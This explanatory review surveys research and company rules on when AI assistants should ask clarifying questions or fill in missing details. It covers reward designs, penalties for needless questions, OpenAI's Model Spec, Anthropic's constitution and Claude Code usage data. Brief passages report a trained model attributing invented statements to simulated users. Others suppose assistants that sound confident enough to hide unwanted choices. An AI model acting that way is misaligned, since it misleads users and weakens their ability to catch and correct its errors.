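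None of these scores covers a user who has no preference. In *iPrefBench*, every missing detail has an intended value, so a question can count as needless because, for example, the answer was already on record, but never because any answer would do. The count of excessive questions in *LHAW* has the same limitation. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares assistants that ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, or decide for themselves, but it also treats every hidden detail as something the user wants.

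Adding indifferent users would make a test much larger. To measure each error rate to within about 10 percentage points, researchers would need roughly 100 cases where a question was necessary and 100 where it wasn't. If only 8% of the volunteers who don't mention a colour care about it, finding 100 who do would take about 1,250 requests. Deleting the colour from 100 requests that name one is much easier, which may be why researchers usually build tests that way. Researchers could compromise by choosing details that about half of people care about, which would take only around 200 requests. But they would learn little about details that few people care about and that do serious harm when they are wrong.

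## Training assistants to choose which details to ask about

Developers shape an assistant's habits partly through preference training. Raters compare two replies to the same message, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they prefer. Suppose one reply to the bake sale request is a finished flyer that names the main hall, and the other is the question "Which hall is it in?" The rater didn't write the request and has no hall in mind, so the flyer looks fine and the question looks like unfinished work.

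*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chatbots guess so often because raters judge one reply at a time and never see the better answer that a question could have led to. Raters may also like long answers more than users do, because a long answer covers several possible wishes. GPT-4 mostly answered vague requests directly or hedged, and seldom asked a short question.

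One of their tests shows that rating a single reply can undervalue a clarifying question. A simulated user wanted a film that met certain conditions, and recommendations were scored by the share of those conditions they met. A clarifying question scored zero at first because it recommended nothing. One turn later, conversations that had started with a question scored much higher, especially when the request had revealed at most one condition.

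Herlihy and colleagues changed the chatbot's prompts but did not retrain it on different ratings, so their explanation remained a conjecture. Their simulated users could be indifferent to some of the four possible conditions, but the score covered only the recommendations. The researchers measured reply length separately, as a burden on the reader, so a pointless question did not lower the score.

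### Judging a question by the next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, changed what the ratings measure. They worked with factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several acceptable answers depending on what the person meant. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
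2. For each acceptable answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. The model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
4. Each option scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose two simulated users each want a flyer for a different hall. Making a flyer for the main hall satisfies one of them, while asking which hall satisfies both, so the model learns to ask. If both users would accept any colour, making a blue flyer satisfies both, and so does asking about the colour first. The rule breaks this tie in favour of making the flyer, so the model learns not to ask about the colour. This rule could teach a model about indifference, but only if the training data included users who accept any answer, and here every simulated user wanted a particular one.

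The table shows how well the final answers matched the desired ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every row except the first, the model always asks one question.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Imitates example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Also learns from ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Also learns from the outcome one turn later | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

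A model, not people, rated the single replies. It was trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of chatbot replies, and its ratings helped little. This supports part of the conjecture. But the ratings were used only to choose between questions, so this comparison doesn't show that raters prefer a full guess to a question.

Learning whether to ask was harder. When Zhang and colleagues let Llama 2 choose, it answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for random choices at the same rate. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). The model seems to have learned more about which questions it could answer than about which were ambiguous.

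### Rewarding the details an assistant recovers

A single extra turn is too short for a request with many missing details. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, an MIT-led study from October 2026, rewards an assistant for what it finds out over a whole conversation. The user wants an image generator to make a picture, and the assistant writes the description that the generator will follow. Each training example works as follows:

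1. **Splitting.** A language model splits a long description of a photograph into 20 or more details. It gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 for importance, and a yes-or-no check.
2. **Hiding.** A program hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing heavier ones more often. A model writes a short request from the rest.
3. **Asking.** The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks. Where the description is silent, this user states no preference.
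4. **Scoring.** The assistant writes its final description, and another model runs the check for each hidden detail.

Let H be the set of hidden details, w_i the weight of detail i, and χ_i(y) equal to 1 if the final description y passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The recovered utility is

u_rec(y) = Σ_{i∈H} w_i χ_i(y) / Σ_{i∈H} w_i

One photograph shows a yellow road sign. The weights of its eight hidden details add up to 5.4, including 0.9 for the horse and buggy on the sign, 0.7 for the direction they face and 0.5 for a tree. An assistant that recovers only the horse and buggy and their direction scores 1.6 / 5.4, or 30%. With equal weights, it would score 2 / 8, or 25%.

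The researchers used equal weights in training. Both versions of the score ranked all their evaluations in the same order, which suggests the weights had little influence. With equal weights, the tree counts as much as the horse and buggy, so the assistant learns to recover as many details as it can, whatever their importance.

The assistant attempts each request 32 times. Training then compares the reward r_j of each attempt with the average of its group:

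A_j = r_j − (1/32) Σ r

Training makes attempts with a positive A_j more likely and those with a negative A_j less likely. If the assistant can guess a detail from the request, most attempts will include it, so including it raises the average and earns little credit. A question that uncovers a detail the other attempts missed earns more credit.

On 78 test requests with a user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. Another version, trained with impatient simulated users who could stop answering at any point, did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

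When the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they asked too few questions. With a patient user, the main version asked roughly 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Across both versions and both kinds of user, recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. This isn't very surprising, because the number of questions was fixed during training, so the assistants had never practised deciding when to stop. Stopping early is a fault only if the user wanted all the details, and a real user might have been glad to skip the last two questions.

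The reward doesn't penalize questions, but their number is limited, so a wasted question takes the place of one that might have recovered a detail. This gives the assistant some reason to avoid subjects on which the simulated user has no preference. About 15% of the answers it received expressed no preference. However, the simulated user has no preference about a detail when the person who described the photograph didn't mention it, so the assistant may have learned what people tend to put in such descriptions rather than what a user would mind the assistant getting wrong.

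### Trying it with people

The researchers then tested the assistant on 76 people, who completed a total of 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they chose, whereas the simulated user had answered a fixed number. The generator then made one image. Each participant did half their rounds with the untrained model and half with the trained one.

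| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Improvement in the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant's improvements were about twice as large but still small in absolute terms. The researchers acknowledge that closer matches may not make users more satisfied. The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one or none, the difference was not significant.

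Participants answered fewer questions from the trained assistant but read and wrote more. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of answers, its questions were 21 words longer and the replies 17 words longer. The untrained model often asked about one thing, such as "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one tended to ask what the background or the scene should include. Counting questions would therefore exaggerate how much effort the trained assistant saved, although the shorter rounds suggest that it saved some.

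Broad questions could also help with indifference. Someone asked "What should be in the background?" can mention the brick wall and leave out the clouds because they don't care about them, whereas a question about the clouds makes them give an answer. The study can't show whether people use broad questions this way, because the researchers told participants to match the photograph as closely as possible and offered a bonus for doing so. Nearly every visible detail therefore mattered, including ones participants wouldn't have cared about in a picture of their own. The researchers say their conclusions still need testing where users tolerate some variation or want the assistant to decide.

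### Asking what is useful and answerable

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied software repair, where users' reports often lack information that an agent needs. They first measured which kinds of information mattered. Removing some information from 700 reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error details, such as a message or a screenshot, had the strongest link with success, but the uncertainty ranges for the different kinds of information overlapped, so their ranking is only approximate.

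They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to ask all its questions at once, before the agent starts work. Its reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that aren't near copies of each other or of questions about other reports.
- **Answerability:** the share that the full report answers.
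- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested, from 0.34 for details of the error to 0.065 for outside references.

A set of questions with a low early score gets no reward. This stops the model from earning points for answerable questions by asking about things the user has already said.

| Before starting work | Reports resolved | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 22.4% | 0 |
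| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Has the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more of the 250 reports than GPT-5, so the two were about equally successful. They differed more clearly in how many questions they asked. CLARITI asked about details of the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models may choose questions better without special training.

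The relevance score discourages extra questions without an explicit penalty. One question about the error scores 0.34. Adding a question about an outside reference lowers the average to about 0.20, even if the answer would help a little. For one report, CLARITI also asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this behavior was a by-product of the reward.

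CLARITI still doesn't learn to tell indifference from ignorance. If the full report doesn't contain the answer, the question counts as unanswerable, whether the user doesn't know or doesn't mind. For a single question this does no harm, since neither user can supply a useful answer. It can matter afterwards, because the agent may choose freely for a user who doesn't mind but should look elsewhere for the answer if the user doesn't know. The importance scores measure what helps software pass its tests, but users may also care about things that no test checks.

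### Comparing a question with going ahead

A conversation can end well even though the question in it was useless, because the assistant might have succeeded anyway. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, published in October, avoid giving credit for such questions. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, their assistant tries both asking and going ahead. The value of asking about a detail z at point h is

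g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here Q is the average result after asking, and V is the average result after going ahead without asking. The difference, Q − V, is the value of information for the actual assistant, not for an ideal one that always makes the best use of an answer. This value is zero if the reply doesn't change what the assistant does, and negative if the reply makes the result worse.

Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help choose between two flights on the same airline, but asking when they need to arrive could. Before each update, CLEAT typically makes two attempts without asking anything, two that first ask about one promising detail and one that first asks about another. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict how much better asking about a detail is than going ahead without asking. In use, the assistant asks about the detail with the highest predicted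 improvement, but only if that improvement is above zero.

The values have to be remeasured throughout training, because the assistant gets better both at using answers and at managing without them. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

On IN3, the collection of requests with graded missing details, CLEAT correctly decided whether to ask a question in 83.95% of cases. The next best method, which imitated example conversations, scored 77.47%, and the untrained model scored 65.74%. All three used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and simulated users. Asking about a complete request counts as a mistake, so an assistant can't get a perfect score by always asking. But the score measures only whether the assistant asks, so an assistant that asks about a trivial detail of a vague request still gets credit.

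CLEAT could learn about indifference without anyone labelling details as unimportant. If a simulated user liked every colour equally, attempts that asked about the colour would do no better than the others, and the measured value of asking would be close to zero. But the controller's predictions of this value contain errors, and CLEAT penalizes questions only if the test it uses specifies a penalty. Suppose there is no penalty and CLEAT considers six details, none of which matter, with each prediction equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. The assistant will ask a question if at least one prediction is above zero, and if the errors are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%. Even a small penalty would prevent most of these questions. Some tests limit the number of turns, which has a similar effect.

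### When users care about only a few details

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who ask questions about medicine, mathematics and everyday reasoning, and who differ in how they want the answer explained. One may want formal definitions and another humour. Each user cares about only two to four of the 20 to 30 possible features, and "I don't have a strong preference" is a valid reply about the others.

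An 8-billion-parameter model that learned only from a reward at the end of each conversation did badly. In one medical example, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. In each conversation, the user replied to four of the five questions that they had no strong preference, but the model carried on as before.

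Bose and colleagues built an alternative called CAPE, which learns from complete records of what many users do and don't care about. After each reply from a new user, it updates its estimate of that user's preferences by Bayes' rule. For example, a user who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions, so CAPE asks about those next. In the table, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

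| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end, five questions | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

In three of the four subjects, giving users what people want on average worked better than asking five badly chosen questions. CAPE's questions added another 4 to 6 points. A good default can therefore help more than a question, and a new training method should have to beat it.

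The MIT-led study also gave its reward only at the end, and this worked, possibly because its requests had about eight hidden details on average, so most questions had a good chance of finding one. When users are indifferent to most things, few questions lead to a reward, and a single score at the end doesn't show which ones did. CAPE's records show this, but someone has to collect them. CAPE also learned only what to ask, not when to stop, because it asked every user five questions.

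Simulated users can distort what a model learns from such rewards. When Bose and colleagues used a more talkative simulated user, the model trained on the final reward began to attribute invented statements to the user, and the simulated user accepted them. Because of the neutrality gap, a simulated user that should have no preference might also invent one and so reward a pointless question.

### Putting a price on questions

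A reward can also include a direct penalty for unhelpful questions. *When and What to Ask* gives a model 0.8 points for a question about at least one item on a list of missing information and 1 point for a question that covers them all. The model loses 0.8 points for a question about nothing on the list and 2 points for answering too early. Because the penalty for a pointless question is smaller, the reward encourages asking when it is unclear whether anything is missing.

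Without a penalty for asking, an assistant can ask many questions for little benefit. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tested an assistant that collects preferences for later tasks, such as a seat preference for a future flight. When the researchers removed the penalty for each question from the assistant's decisions, it asked 1.79 times as many questions. Its task score rose by 0.070, but its score after subtracting the penalties fell by 0.257. The size of that drop depends on the penalty the researchers chose.

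The following example, with invented figures, shows how a penalty for asking questions works when some details have zero weight. A volunteer asks an assistant for a flyer but leaves out five details. Each detail's weight is how much the volunteer would lose if the assistant got it wrong.

| Missing detail | Weight | Chance of a right guess | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 4 | 0% | 4 |
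| Hall | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| Style of the drawing | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0 | Any colour will do | 0 |
| Border | 0 | Any border will do | 0 |

The reward is the total weight of the details the assistant gets right, minus a penalty for each question it asks. The next table shows the average reward for five strategies, with the best in each column in bold.

| The assistant asks about | Price 0 | Price 0.1 | Price 1 | Price 3 | Price 5 |
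|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| Sponsor | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | **4.5** | 2.5 |
| Sponsor and hall | 9.5 | 9.3 | **7.5** | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Sponsor, hall and drawing | **10** | **9.7** | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| All five | **10** | 9.5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |

Without a penalty for asking, the assistant has no reason to leave out the two questions about the colour and the border. A penalty of 0.1 per question is enough to remove those two and keep the useful ones. At 1, the assistant guesses the style of the drawing instead of asking, which is reasonable if the volunteer is busy. At 5, it asks nothing, and the flyer goes out without the bakery's name.

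Training that compares attempts within a group could make this silence hard to undo. While the penalty for asking is 5, attempts that ask a question tend to score below the silent ones, so questions become rarer. Eventually all 32 attempts may be silent. Their rewards then differ only because some guesses were luckier than others, and nothing in the group shows what a question would have achieved. Lowering the penalty to 1 won't help until some attempt happens to ask.

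A penalty for each question can't make up for wrong weights either. Suppose the training examples come from finished flyers that happened to have green backgrounds and thin borders, and each of these details gets a weight of 1. If the assistant has a 25% chance of guessing each detail right, asking about it seems to gain 0.75. With a penalty of 0.6, the assistant would still ask about the colour and the border, but it wouldn't ask about the drawing, which the volunteer does care about. When the user delegates the layout to the assistant, a weight of zero would let it choose one at random, so the reward has to score the quality of its choice while still penalizing a question about it.

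The right penalty for asking a question also varies between users. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a model trained with many combinations of penalties. Its average reward improved under all of them, though the reward could be negative when the penalty for each word it wrote was high. On a set of factual questions, the model answered directly more often than before, and it asked more clarifying questions when the request was ambiguous. Such a model could adapt to users in a hurry if it had a way to identify them.

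Even with the right weights and penalty for asking, training can't teach an assistant to tell apart users whose requests look the same. In the earlier example, 8 volunteers in 100 have a favourite colour, and asking gains 0.12 points on average. The assistant therefore learns to ask all 100 if the penalty is 0.1, and none of them if it is 0.2. To ask only the eight, it needs a clue in the request or the files, such as a folder of earlier flyers in which every event has its own colour.

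## The written rules and recorded behaviour of deployed assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how the companies want their assistants to handle missing details. Anthropic's usage records give some idea of what happens in practice when people use an assistant.

### OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the assistant to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking a question. This is the value-of-information calculation without the numbers. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then, and reorganised it in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the reorganised Spec with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the assistant probably still has to make this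 trade-off, even if the wording has changed.

Under the 2025 rule, the assistant should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. It should attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too unclear. Where possible, it should start preliminary work while it waits for an answer. Trivial questions can waste the user's time, so it may be better to state an assumption the user can correct.

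The Spec illustrates the rule with short examples, including these:

| The request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, unless its memory shows that the user follows one of them |
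| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the reply | Assume a common environment and mention it in a comment in the code |
| Questions to ask a nurse before a procedure | Write "your nurse", which avoids guessing whether the nurse is a woman |

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should guess which Rochester a user means but ask which Giants they mean. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a guess about Rochester is probably more likely to be right. If 85% of people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York, guessing that city is wrong 15% of the time. "The Giants" could be a baseball team in San Francisco, an American football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan, so a guess might be wrong about half the time. The assistant may also answer for all the teams at once.

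An assistant can sometimes avoid a choice altogether, as in the nurse example, where two halls in the same building shared one address.

The Valentine's card is a less convincing case for asking. Only the user can supply the memories, so a question about those makes sense. But a user who hasn't thought about the tone may not know whether it should be romantic or funny, and two short drafts might help more than a question. Another user may want any pleasant card to sign before work. OpenAI rejects a generic card because it "would not really advance the conversation", which assumes that the user wants something personal.

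The rule doesn't address how stating trivial assumptions makes an important one harder to find. If the assistant reported its choice of typeface, margins, border, colour, paper and hall for the flyer, the volunteer would have to pick out the hall, the only choice that matters. To get the volunteer to check the hall, the assistant should mention it first and leave out the margins.

To help the assistant decide what is trivial, the Spec also says it should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being", and so avoid unnecessary questions. In the terms of the earlier formula, this means starting from *c*, the share of all users who care about a detail. That works for paper size in a village where everyone uses A4, but not for a committee that gives each event its own colour, because the average person has no such system. Evidence about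 the particular user overrides the assumption, but only once the assistant has come across it.

### Filling in details during autonomous work

An assistant that books travel or edits files can't ask about every step. OpenAI added two principles for such work in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. One requires a "scope of autonomy", an agreement about which parts of the task the assistant may carry out, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop for approval. The other requires the assistant to limit side effects and tell the user about them.

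In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, including flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant lists its plan, in which it assumes the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and gives itself 24 hours to finish. The user mentioned none of these, and the budget is a guess, but the user can correct all three in one reply.

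A list like this takes the user much less effort than three separate questions, and it shows them details they may never have considered. A traveller who hadn't thought about a budget will probably have a view once they see $4,000. But the list covers only the gaps the assistant noticed. If the assistant overlooked the traveller's need for a step-free hotel, the traveller has to notice that it's missing, which is harder than correcting a line on the list.

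OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow. A user who has to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything. Needless questions then waste time and make the user's later approvals less informative. If the volunteer has clicked "yes" to the typeface, the margins and the border, another "yes" to the hall is weak evidence that they read the question.

If the assistant is still unsure after starting work, it should choose an action that is acceptable across the plausible scenarios, much as in Li and colleagues' rule, and avoid large risks the user hasn't approved. When no action suits every scenario, it can often choose one that is easy to undo. In the Spec's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant proposes archiving them instead and showing a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, so the user loses little if it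 guesses wrong about which emails are unwanted.

### Which defaults a hint can change

An assistant's defaults apply until a user expresses a preference, so it matters what counts as expressing one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" and divides them into two levels. Hints can change guideline-level defaults, such as tone and style. For instance, a user who wants the assistant to talk like a pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. Only an explicit instruction can change user-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

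The rule on clarifying questions is a guideline, so hints can also change how often the assistant asks. A volunteer who types in a rush and has answered two questions with "whatever" has given the assistant good reason to stop asking about the border. The same hints shouldn't make it less careful about ordering 200 copies. In the 2025 version, the rule on side effects was at the highest level, which users can't override. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version moved it to the user level, where a user can relax it by saying so explicitly but not just by sounding impatient.

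This two-level scheme suits the problem of silence fairly well. If the assistant misreads a hint about style, the user sees the result and can object, but misreading a hint about honesty or side effects does damage that the user may not see. Cahyono found that a stored note about short answers led models to drop safety warnings. The scheme would also rule this out if the model treats a missing warning as a matter of honesty rather than length. The 2025 Spec supports treating it that way, because its rule against lying covers withholding information that would materially change what the user understands.

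The October 2026 version relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people prefer. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. So if a volunteer's first three flyers were blue, the model might reasonably default to blue for the fourth, unless the volunteer asks for green.

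A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version limits such judgement, because a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but it may not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. The same limit applies when a user has not yet formed a preference. If an assistant is fairly sure that the volunteer would choose the photograph over the drawing after seeing both, it can put the photograph in the first draft, but it should still tell the volunteer that there was a choice.

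Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If that is right, they will be of limited help in telling ambiguity from indifference. It is already obvious that an assistant should ask before emptying a bank account and needn't ask about margins. A harder case is the language of the flyer, where most volunteers would be content with English but a few would be embarrassed by it.

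### What Claude's constitution adds

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, addresses the same problem by distinguishing the kinds of things a user can want, three of which concern unstated details.

| Kind of want | Anthropic's example | On the flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires: what the user wants from this exchange | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from | A finished flyer, possibly with a second version of the drawing |
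| Final goals: the purpose behind the request | Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them | Visitors who find the right hall and can eat safely, which is a reason to bring up the allergen notice |
| Background desiderata: standards the user takes for granted | Someone's code should stay in the programming language they are using | A4 paper |

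The happy example shows a request being read too literally. The user wrote "a word", but people who ask for a synonym often want to compare a few. A short list saves them a second message, and the assistant doesn't need to ask which shade of happiness they mean. The constitution also gives an example of reading a request too liberally, in which an assistant asked to make an essay flow better rewrites its argument. The user probably doesn't want the content changed.

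Background desiderata are difficult for an assistant that relies on questions. By Anthropic's definition, users wouldn't mention these standards even if asked to spell out their goals, so an open question such as "Is there anything you particularly want on it?" would not prompt them to mention A4. The assistant has to know what is usual for people in the user's position, as Horn's R principle also requires.

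Under its constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what the user wants, without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The constitution doesn't define genuine ambiguity. Waiting for a human can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making a choice that is clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

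### Who decides that a detail is trivial

Under both sets of rules, the assistant decides, although it has the least information about the user's wishes. OpenAI's 2025 text has it start from an average, reasonable person and adjust for context. Anthropic's has it start from the purpose of the particular request and work out which details would serve that purpose. The two methods give the same answer for paper size. Anthropic's seems more likely to reveal that the allergen notice is missing, because the need for one follows from the purpose of a bake sale, whereas an average organiser wouldn't think of it.

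OpenAI describes people as the Model Spec's primary audience, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. A user who wants to know whether a chatbot should have asked about Rochester can look up that example in OpenAI's text, but a Claude user would have to apply a general principle from the constitution.

Neither approach has a clear place for indifference. Immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata are all things the user wants, so they don't cover a colour the volunteer doesn't mind about. OpenAI's word "trivial" comes closer, but it describes how little harm a wrong choice would usually do. A colour that is trivial to most people can still matter to a volunteer who has promised the committee a green flyer.

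The volunteer can overrule the assistant's choice only if they know it made one. OpenAI prefers that the assistant state its assumptions, which lets the volunteer overrule its choices on the details it thinks worth mentioning. For the details it doesn't mention, both companies depend on the assistant's judgement being good.

### Whether models follow the rules

Compliance tests only roughly measure how well models follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published rules, with the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering all parts of OpenAI's Model Spec that apply to text. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o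 to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model compared, scored 87%.

None of these headline figures measures clarifying questions separately. Guo and Wolfe's 596 conversations are divided among 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three each. A score for one clause would therefore give very little information, since a model that failed one of three conversations would get 67%. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and the published test leaves out autonomous work, where a choice made without telling the user can do the most harm.

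The grading method would limit even a larger test. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short note on what counts as compliance in that conversation. A reply passes if the median of five scores is at least 6. For the Rochester request, the note would have to specify in advance that guessing is right. The test can then show whether a model's replies match OpenAI's view of which details are trivial, but it includes no user who could disagree with that view.

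Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores don't reflect how important each situation is or how often it comes up. Companies don't promise full compliance. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Researchers need records of real use to find out how assistants behave with users.

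### When Claude Code stops and when people interrupt it

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of recorded behaviour that covers Claude Code, an assistant that writes and changes software. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped more often than people interrupted it.

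This is what a sensible assistant would do, but it doesn't show that Claude Code chooses its questions well. Complex tasks leave more details unspecified. Suppose a simple task leaves out two and a complex one leaves out 20. An assistant that asks twice as often on the complex task is asking about each detail only a fifth as often. It may be picking out the important ones, or it may be deciding many more things by itself.

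When Claude Code stopped, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. The larger figure suggests that many decisions become visible only after the work has begun. A user who asks for a faster search page may not know there are two ways to speed it up, one of which uses more memory. Their request wasn't careless, and closer attention to its wording would not have revealed the choice.

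The 35% includes users who had a firm view about memory, users who had none until they saw the options, and users who would have been happy with either and were only delayed. Researchers would need to see the users' replies to tell these groups apart, and a reply like "the first one is fine" would still be hard to interpret.

When people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of their interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Those interruptions suggest that something about the task mattered and Claude Code either lacked it or got it wrong. But missing context and corrections call for different remedies. If a user stopped the work to mention that the company's servers run an old version of a program, a question beforehand might have helped. If Claude Code misread a clear instruction, it needed to read more carefully.

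The figure also leaves out users who weren't watching. Roughly 20% of new users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40% among experienced users. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to letting the assistant work and stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, the lack of an interruption means different things in the two groups, because a new user who approved a step at least had it in front of them, while an experienced user may not have seen it.

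Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude users made about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of execution decisions (how to do it), with Claude making the rest. This looks like large-scale delegation. For example, a volunteer might decide to make a flyer for a bake sale and leave the line breaks to the assistant.

The split doesn't show that users were content with the other 80% of execution decisions. Users were probably indifferent to some of them, and others probably followed the usual practice, but some may have been important choices that looked technical. Including the bakery's name on the flyer can look like a minor wording decision in a layout job, yet leaving it out would break a promise. Percentages of decisions also give a line break the same weight as a sponsor.

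### What an absent correction means

When users say nothing, several different things look the same in a log, yet this is where developers are most tempted to use logs as evidence. If people rarely change the colour of their flyers, for example, a developer can't conclude from the log alone that they don't care about it.

| Why the volunteer didn't correct the colour | What the assistant should do next time |
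|---|---|
| Any colour would have done | Pick any readable colour |
| They wanted the assistant to choose, and it chose well | Choose with the same care |
| They disliked it, but not enough to write a message | Mention that changing it is easy |
| They changed it themselves in another program | Use the new colour, if the assistant can see the file |
| They never looked closely | State the choice where they will see it |

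Users' silence can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an assistant settles 1,000 details without mentioning them, and users would object to 150 of these choices if they looked closely. If they report 38% of those 150, the rate at which participants in *Is That Clear?* reported planted errors, the log will contain 57 corrections. The correction rate will be 5.7%, although users would object to 15% of the choices. Of the 943 uncorrected choices, 93, or about one in ten, will be ones that users would object to.

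Correction counts can also mislead a comparison between two assistants. A second assistant might make 250 unwanted choices in 1,000 but describe its work so confidently that users report only 20% of them. Its log would contain 50 corrections, fewer than the first assistant's 57, although it makes many more mistakes. A developer who rewards a low correction rate would choose the worse assistant, and might train later ones to sound just as confident.

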